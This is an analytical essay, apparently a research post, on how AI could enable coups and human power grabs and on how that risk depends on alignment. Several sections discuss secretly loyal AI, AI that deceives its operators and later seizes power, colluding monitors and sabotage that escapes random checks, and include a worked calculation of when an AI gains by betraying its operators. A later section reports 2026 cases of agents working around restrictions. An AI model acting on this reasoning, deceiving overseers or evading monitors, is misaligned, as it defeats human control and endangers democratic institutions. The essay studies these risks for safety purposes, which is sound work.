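Officers will oppose the plotters only if they think q is above 80 per cent. If the plotters can lower that estimate from 90 to 70 per cent, all the officers will stay out, and the plotters' few battalions will face no opposition.

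AI could also help loyal officers. If it let them confirm within minutes that most other units were ready to resist, q would rise again. They could then immediately check the plotters' claim to have the army's support, which officers could seldom do when the only news came from a captured radio station.

The outcome is worse if most officers rely on the same AI for advice. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which an army has several AI suppliers, but nearly everyone uses one adviser because it is slightly better than the rest. A few officers hack it and make it tell the whole army that the coup has broad support. A slight lead in quality matters here because nearly everyone then chooses the same product. Plotters who control its advice can exploit that lead even if someone else built the model.

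Robots would follow whatever rule their designers had chosen instead of making the officers' calculation. Davidson told AXRP that secretly loyal systems might need to make up only about 10 per cent of an army if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction favours whichever side has forces that will act, so programming robots to stay out of political disputes could make a coup easier, even though it seems a cautious default when they cannot determine which side is acting legally.

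Plotters also have to govern after they seize power. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the army eventually gave up power because so many people were unhappy with how it ran the country. He warns that sufficiently capable AI could replace people who refused to cooperate. Near-human-level AI could replace many of them in ministries and offices, but it would be less useful against a strike by dockers, lorry drivers or power-station engineers unless the new rulers also had capable robots.

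### What courts and legislatures can do with equal AI

A court with good AI can search the law and draft a ruling in hours, but it still depends on others to enforce the ruling. In 1957, President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that Black students could attend a school that federal courts had ordered to admit them. Courts have no soldiers of their own, so they could not count on this kind of help if the president were breaking the law.

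A ruling may still change what soldiers do. Officers who are unsure whether others will resist can all see the ruling, and each knows that the others have seen it. This could raise q above the 80 per cent that the officers in the example need. Faster legal work would help most here, because the ruling has to come before the officers accept the coup as finished.

Courts spend much of their time on steps that AI cannot shorten. Suppose a case takes 60 days, with 10 for research and drafting and 50 for notice periods, hearings and deliberation. AI that does the research and drafting ten times as fast reduces the total to 51 days. If preparations for a takeover also take 60 days, but 50 of those are planning and paperwork, the same AI reduces the total to 15 days. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, though they then have to rule on less evidence.

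Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest giving courts a more direct power. Large groups of autonomous weapons could require several people's approval before following an order, and a court could veto unlawful orders. If the weapons' software enforced the veto, the court would not need anyone's cooperation during a coup. But it would need cooperation earlier, first when the army chose the software and then to prevent anyone from replacing it.

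Legislatures can cut off money, change the law and remove a leader, but they need votes to do so. Davidson told Gultasli that the US Congress is often gridlocked and has been largely unable to pass meaningful AI laws. He expects political crises to unfold perhaps ten times as fast as in the past, so a legislature taking one day to decide would be like one taking ten days now. He would rather have AI advise legislators and help them negotiate than give one leader the power to act quickly.

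Presidents and generals can also adopt AI without waiting for hundreds of people to agree. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) notes that the American military was already using Anthropic's Claude in its operations in Iran. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examines a framework under which the American government is to see the best models up to 30 days before their release. In October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

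It is less clear how much judges and legislators use AI, but a delay in adopting it would matter far more than 30 days of early access. If effective compute doubles every six months, a 30-day lead gives the executive only about 12 per cent more. If a legislature takes 18 months to approve and install a system that the executive uses at once, the executive's AI has eight times the effective compute of the legislature's, even if both could buy the same models on the same day.

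Legislators could demand a vote before the executive installs its AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a process like the US Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Developers now try to give their models something like good character, to guide them where the rules are unclear. Good character is hard to define in law, but legislators could judge it case by case, as they do with nominees. They would also be voting while the executive still needed their consent, which is a large advantage over voting during a coup. But a president's own party might approve a system loyal to the president, and legislators without technical staff would have to trust the seller's tests.

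### The American government against Anthropic

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter on June 12 ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

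David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Gizmodo reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

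The government's legal position was weak in places. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis plausible but noted that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rules cover releasing technology such as source code to foreigners, but someone who sends a question to a model receives only an answer. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The department's letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, though the order applied to all foreigners.

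None of these doubts delayed the order. The company Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on June 23, when the models had been unavailable for 11 days. On June 26 the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

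The government did not need better AI to win. Anthropic's executives and most of its staff could face prosecution in the United States, and the government could have sent police to its offices if the company had refused. Anthropic also depended on others for its computers. Rozenshtein notes that the partner that raised the alarm was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies its computing power. If an AI company refuses to switch off a model, a government may be able to order the company's suppliers to do it.

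But Anthropic was not trying to seize power. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The episode shows that a law-abiding company with a modest lead will obey an order it considers wrong. A company planning a coup might hide its best model or pretend to comply.

The order would also have been a poor defence against such a company, because it did not require American employees to stop using the models. A group of American executives could have kept access after customers lost it. To stop a plot inside the company, the government would have had to inspect how staff used the models or take control of the computers that ran them.

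The same power would be useful to a president planning a coup. The order gave few reasons and took effect before any judge had considered whether it was lawful. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already criticised an executive order on AI from earlier that month for relying on broad presidential discretion and seeking to avoid accountability in the courts. The American evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about a head of state than about the head of a company when rivals have similar AI.

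### Renting AI from an opponent

Most courts, parties and newspapers cannot build their own leading models, so they have to rent them, and the company or government they oppose may be able to cut them off. When the Commerce Department eased the June restrictions, it gave Anthropic a list of "trusted partners" that could use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, the list included government agencies and large companies. The executive branch thus chose who could use one of the country's most capable models, and its own agencies were among the first.

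Going to another company might not have helped. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor reports that OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. One government could therefore influence access to the newest models of two competing companies.

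In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries CNBC reporting, described officials deciding which organisations could use the latest models. Until then, AI companies had mostly made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the restrictions, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An excluded court or opposition party could therefore have kept working with models some months behind the newest. Those might be enough for legal research or organising a protest, but the lag would be more serious for a state government trying to protect its networks from an attacker with the newest model.

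Companies can also refuse to serve governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want contracts that forbid officials to use AI for a coup, and point out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 shows how hard it may be to enforce such terms. The two disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Segal saw this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later wrote that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic from its building "forever".

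A government can more easily punish one supplier if others have equally good products. Suppose a president wants military AI that ignores the law, and each capable company has an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing to build it. The chance that at least one agrees rises from 30 per cent with one company to 83 per cent with five (1 − 0.7^5). So although parity among companies makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, it can make it easier for a president to find a willing supplier.

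An army could prevent this by requiring two suppliers for every weapon. Davidson's example is a robot that one company's AI controls and another company's AI can shut down. The president in the example would then need at least two of the five companies to agree, which has a 47 per cent chance. The arrangement helps even more against secret loyalties. If each supplier's system has an independent 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is 0.25 per cent. If both suppliers built their systems with the same company's AI, the chance could rise back to 5 per cent.

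Shutdown powers are also dangerous, because a plotter may only need most of the army to do nothing. A company with a small force of its own could use its shutdown power to keep the rest of the army out of the fight. If either of the two systems could disable a robot, the chance that a disloyal system could do so would be almost 10 per cent. This is a reason to add an independent switch that lets human officers restore control, as well as one that turns the weapons off.

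The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that politics can also reduce the number of suppliers. A president who wanted a single obedient supplier could exclude the others one at a time, giving a security reason for each. A legal requirement to use several suppliers would make this harder, but only if a court or legislature could enforce it.

### A company with a much larger lead

The government acted against models it already knew about. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with officials and outside experts for weeks before releasing the model to the public. A company with superhuman AI might never release it, preferring to use its computing power to improve the AI further. Davidson told Gultasli that improvements in AI software are especially hard to govern because they do not require new data centres that outsiders can see. Officials might not learn how far ahead the company was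 until it no longer needed their permission.

The government could also do without Anthropic's newest models for a few weeks because other companies had similar ones. It could not do without the AI of a company that was years ahead and ran the army's logistics, the tax system and the defence of government networks. Shutting down that AI might hurt the government more than the company. Segal argues that companies are already gaining powers comparable in some respects to those of countries, and might be able to cut weaker states off from AI during a dispute over taxes or regulation.

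Segal writes that the leading companies could use superintelligence to seize power by launching cyberattacks, wielding political influence or creating new weapons. They might block an order like the one in June before it was sent, for example by reading officials' messages or persuading the few people who had to approve it. Anthropic's modest lead did not give it these options.

Faster AI progress would also make delay more valuable to the company. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 19 days. In the fast scenario that Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed, effective compute might grow a millionfold in six months, or about fourfold in 19 days. A company that could keep officials arguing about the law for that long while its AI kept improving would end up in a much stronger position.

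A company with superhuman AI would still depend at first on data centres that police could enter and power lines that a utility could cut. The AI might be able to protect them or copy itself elsewhere, but this would take time unless the company had prepared. A government therefore has its best chance of stopping such a company before the company controls weapons or factories of its own, but officials are also least likely to be sure at that stage that they need to act.

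## Whether a successful power grab depends on solving hard alignment

A company far ahead of everyone else could overpower a government only if its AI did what the company's executives wanted. Hard alignment means ensuring this even when they cannot check the AI's work. Nobody has solved it, so the argument from parity suggests a limit on the danger of human power grabs. It can be restated as two premises and a conclusion:

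1. While rivals have similar AI, only a superhuman lead is decisive.
2. Superhuman AI serves its operators only if somebody has solved hard alignment.
3. So human power grabs succeed mainly where somebody has solved hard alignment.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept only part of the claim about parity, since they still see a serious risk when several companies have similar AI. The forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* rejects the claim more firmly. It argues that "automation alone shifts power even in a multipolar world" (one with several centres of power), because leaders no longer need the cooperation of workers and soldiers.

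The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *The Problem* that developers are very far from being able to "make wishes" with superintelligence. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it does not help to have well-meaning people in the lead in a race between developers, because present techniques "do not yield AIs that do what their operators intend". Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" assumes that they can control it.

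*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that success in alignment may increase the danger of concentrated power, because a perfectly obedient AI is a better tool for concentrating it.

### Taking power without a superhuman lead

Many coups succeeded before anyone had AI. Neither side had a lead in it, and the plotters won through rank, surprise or control of a few battalions. A modest lead in AI may not be enough to win a power grab when rivals have similar systems, but a group can still win by other means. The argument needs the stronger premise that when rivals have similar AI, no one can seize power without a superhuman lead.

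AI could make old-fashioned coups rarer, for example by helping loyal officers confirm that others will resist. But it also creates advantages that do not come from having a better model, such as a president's control of a robot army. Davidson told AXRP that such a president would not need brilliant AI advice, because "the strategy was just quite obvious".

The president does need the robots to obey. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, pointed out that the technology behind this route "is just alignment", so research that makes AI more obedient would not prevent it. But this is the easier kind of alignment, because people can watch a robot guard a building or clear a street and judge whether it followed the order. There would still be some doubt about whether the robots would obey during a coup, since nobody can fully rehearse one without revealing it.

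*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, disputes the idea that similar AI keeps rivals in check. It describes a scenario in which several groups have AI that follows orders and can improve itself, and any of them can tell its AI to hide, build automated factories, develop better weapons and attack. The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which all would do better if everyone held back, but each does better by striking first. It predicts that the most ruthless group will strike first, because more ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

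The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will attack. If each had a 2 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be 45 per cent with three groups and 98 per cent with 20.

A commenter argued that the essay contradicts itself. If striking first works so well, the first group with such AI could use the same methods to stop anyone else from building it. If that is too hard, a surprise attacker could not stop new rivals from displacing it. The author replied that stopping others might be possible but bloody, so cautious people would put it off. In either case, the attacker wins by secretly improving its AI until its rivals cannot match it. The essay gives a reason to doubt that parity will last, but it does not show that a modest lead is decisive.

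### Whether a million copies count as superhuman

Conspirators with exclusive access to near-human-level AI could run a million copies of it. Together, the copies could do more planning and programming than any ministry, even if none were smarter than a good official. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks it is unclear what advantage superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat better than people.

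Someone defending the argument could call this workforce superhuman, since no human organisation could match it. That would preserve the claim that only a superhuman lead is decisive, but it would undermine the claim that making a superhuman AI obey requires solving hard alignment. Hard alignment is hard because people cannot judge the AI's work, but they can judge the work of any one of these copies. The argument holds only if "superhuman" means the same thing in both claims.

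A million copies working at human speed produce 24 million hours of work a day, too much for a small group to check in full. If a dozen conspirators each spend ten hours a day checking, and check work 20 times as fast as a copy produces it, they can review 2,400 hours of it, or 0.01 per cent. Suppose they pick one-hour pieces at random and recognise any sabotage they see. If one piece in 1,000 contains sabotage, they have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one example that day. If only ten of the 24 million pieces contain it, their chance is 0.1 per cent.

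Random checks can therefore reveal widespread disobedience but will probably miss a few well-placed acts, though more reviewers would help. With a single superhuman system, the conspirators might have time to read everything it wrote and still not recognise the sabotage, and extra human reviewers would not recognise it either.

Other copies of the AI could review its work, but Carlsmith notes that copies of one model are likely to share the same flaws in alignment, and that AI systems that monitor one another may collude. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of sabotage, together they miss only 0.8 per cent if their errors are independent, but the full 20 per cent in the worst case. An ordinary company could reduce this problem by using another developer's AI as a reviewer. Conspirators who did so would risk revealing their plans to that developer, unless they ran an open-weight model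 on their own computers.

### When an AI would turn on its operators

An AI with goals of its own may still obey if disobeying is unlikely to advance those goals. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from their employer. The employee's decision depends on how appealing they find an honest life, how much they dislike lying and stealing, how likely they are to get away with it, and what would happen if they were caught.

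Take an AI for which serving its operators is worth 1, holding power itself is worth 10, and a failed attempt costs 10. If p is its chance of success, betrayal is worthwhile when

10p − 10(1 − p) > 1

which requires p to be above 55 per cent. A near-human-level AI in a world full of similar systems might have a 5 per cent chance of keeping power for itself, so it would obey. A superhuman AI with exactly the same goals and a 99 per cent chance would not.

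Parity could thus make AI more useful to conspirators, because rivals' systems that could stop the conspirators could also stop their AI from betraying them. They would then need less alignment than the argument supposes. But their plan weakens this protection, because they have to give the AI control of weapons or networks and remove the people who could stop it, both of which raise p. An AI may also misjudge its chances and rebel when it is likely to fail.

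### Coups with AI that only seems loyal

A leader can stage a successful coup without solving alignment, even if the AI behind it later betrays them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think few people would attempt a coup with obviously misaligned AI. But people might unwittingly use AI that deceives them about its goals, and such coups "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI takes power for itself. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave the example of a president who believes that a robot army is loyal, uses it to stage a coup, and so prepares the way for an AI takeover.

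The claim about obedience is therefore too strong if success means overthrowing a government, which would be enough for citizens to lose their democracy. It is more plausible if success means keeping power for decades.

A leader who still seemed to be in charge after the coup could not be sure that the AI was obedient. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance beforehand that it was, and that an obedient AI would hand over power 90 per cent of the time. If a disobedient AI would do so only 5 per cent of the time, a handover raises the chance that the AI is obedient to 89 per cent. But a disobedient AI might find a human figurehead useful for a while. If a disobedient AI would hand over power 40 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 49 per cent.

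Fear that their AI would betray them may stop some people from attempting a power grab. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason power might stay distributed. Filan suggested to Davidson that an executive who manages to give an AI a secret loyalty has proof that AI can hide its goals, and should wonder whether this one is hiding others. Even an executive who was 95 per cent confident in the AI's loyalty would be giving up a comfortable life for a plan with a one-in-20 chance of disaster.

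Davidson was not convinced, arguing that a company could use a million AI systems to train a model to pass outsiders' tests, whereas a scheming model would have to work out how to pass them without help. He therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme by itself. He also argued that a company that had already accepted the risk of releasing a model would see little extra risk in making it secretly loyal. Filan replied that a plotter would have to spread the AI more widely than planned. Davidson agreed that a plotter who worried about misalignment might hesitate to put the AI into the army.

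How much this fear deters people depends on how much they want power. Someone who values ruling only 5 per cent more than a comfortable life would not accept a one-in-20 chance of losing everything. Someone who values ruling twice as much as a comfortable life would accept any chance below one in two.

### Obeying orders without sharing values

Some alignment researchers hope to build AI with good values, but a conspirator needs only AI that follows orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that obedience is easier to achieve than good values, partly because people can correct an obedient system's mistakes as they go. A commenter under *The Alignment Trap* argued that almost any technique for giving AI good values would work even better for making it follow instructions, since keeping a human in charge avoids several of the worst problems. *Extreme concentration of power over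 ASI* (artificial superintelligence) says the first AI systems with general human-level ability are fairly likely to follow instructions, which could leave one or a few people in control.

Obedience and good values can also fail separately. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that if an AI seized power, its training in obedience must have failed, but it might still have fairly good values. A conspirator would want an obedient AI that does not care whom it hurts.

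*The Problem* gives reasons to doubt that developers can achieve even obedience. They can reward the behaviour they want, but they cannot choose or inspect the goals that produce it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they developed a taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped them do so until they invented junk food. Training an AI to follow orders might likewise give it a goal that matches obedience only in familiar situations, and a coup would be an unfamiliar one. An AI that persistently pursues any goal also has a reason to resist being changed or switched off.

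### Using near-human-level AI to align its successors

Conspirators might get help with hard alignment from AI whose work they can check. They could use it to train and monitor a slightly better system, then use that one to train and monitor the next. Davidson thinks this kind of "bootstrapping might work" for superhuman AI. Carlsmith similarly expects earlier generations of AI to help test and restrain the first superintelligence, though those earlier AIs might collude with it.

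Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If it takes ten steps to get from near-human-level to superhuman AI, and each preserves obedience with 95 per cent probability, the last system has a 60 per cent chance of being obedient. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent. If developers also need three months to test each new system, the ten steps take two and a half years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that they would have that long. *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best scientists, because computers are faster than brains, can have more memory and are easier to expand. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and was far better than any person within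 three days.

Go is a poor guide to politics because a program can play millions of games and always find out who won. General ability has developed less evenly than skill at Go, which fits the institute's prediction of a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Bootstrapping would be easier if AI became very good at finding sabotage before it became good at hiding it, but even the early steps could fail if it became good at hiding sabotage first.

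A group racing its rivals would have the least time. With a three-month lead, it could test one new system before the others caught up.

### Imperfect obedience in 2026

Developers cannot fully control even today's AI. In 2026, AI companies reported that their agents sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, and models reached real systems during security tests, even though skilled teams had built these systems and set limits on them.

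An agent can ruin a secret plan without betraying its operators. If the plan involves 200 tasks and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of staying within its instructions on each one, it has only a 13 per cent chance of doing so on all of them. At 99.9 per cent per task, that chance rises to 82 per cent. Most lapses would do no harm, but one message to the wrong person could expose the plan. This risk is smaller for a president who acts openly than for an executive who depends on secrecy.

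On the other hand, AI companies rely on their agents for a great deal of work despite these failures, and a conspirator might do the same. The incidents are also weak evidence about hard alignment, because people could find out afterwards what the agents had done, which might not be possible with a superhuman system.

### How better alignment would change the risk

A simple formula shows how much the chance of a successful power grab depends on hard alignment. Let q be the chance that a modest lead is enough, s the chance that a superhuman lead arises, and a the chance that superhuman AI obeys the people trying to take power. If somebody tries, the chance of success is

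P = q + (1 − q)sa

Either a modest lead is enough for a power grab to succeed, or success requires both a superhuman lead and an AI that obeys. Routes that depend on holding office, such as the president's robot army, also count towards q because they do not require superhuman AI. The values in the table are invented, with s set to 0.5.

| Chance that a modest lead is enough (q) | P if superhuman AI obeys 20% of the time | P if it obeys 80% of the time |
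|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

If a modest lead is almost never enough, the improvement in obedience makes success about three and a half times as likely. If a modest lead is enough 30 per cent of the time, the same improvement makes success only about 1.6 times as likely, because there would be a 30 per cent chance of success even if superhuman AI never obeyed anyone. The argument from parity is therefore a good approximation only when a modest lead is rarely enough. But the improvement still adds 21 percentage points in the 30 per cent case, so alignment progress could raise the risk considerably even if modest leads are dangerous too.

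Better alignment could also encourage more people to attempt a power grab. Davidson told AXRP that solving alignment would raise the risk of a coup to the extent that people knew about it. Suppose q is 0.02 and someone with a superhuman lead tries to seize power with probability t. The second part of the formula then becomes (1 − q)sat. With a at 0.2 and t at 0.1, P is 3 per cent. Raising a to 0.8 doubles P to 6 per cent. If news of the improvement also raises t to 0.3, P reaches 14 per cent.

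However, better alignment also makes superhuman AI less likely to escape human control. In the top row of the table, the chance that a power grab relies on superhuman AI that then disobeys falls from 39 to 10 per cent, and the chance of success rises by the same 29 percentage points. Whether this is an improvement depends on which outcome would be worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction. Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, because people willing to seize power may be unusually selfish or cruel, while developers train AI to be kind. He accepts that an AI takeover would suggest this training had failed.

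Developers can also use alignment techniques to make AI refuse to help with a power grab. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI to follow the law and to reject requests to build secret loyalties into new models. Such refusals lower a in the formula, which measures obedience to the people seizing power. Suppose that superhuman AI reliably does what its developers trained it to do 80 per cent of the time, but that half of those reliable systems refuse to help. Then a is 0.4, and with q at 0.02, P is 22 per cent instead of 41. Three-quarters of them would have to refuse to bring P back to 12 per cent.

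Someone still has to decide which orders an AI should refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that if the AI tried to infer what the people who wrote its rules meant, those people would have too much power. They also warn that if it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup, and that if it relied on its own reading of the text, it might accept a loophole nobody foresaw. They recommend testing both the rules and the models against as many unusual cases as possible. None of these measures would stop a plotter who controlled the training and could remove the refusals.

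Even perfect refusals by superhuman AI cannot bring P below q. Lowering q requires other measures, such as checking whom military AI obeys and giving courts and legislatures the same models as the executive. Some of this work also reduces the danger from misaligned AI, because an audit for secret loyalties may also find goals that nobody intended.
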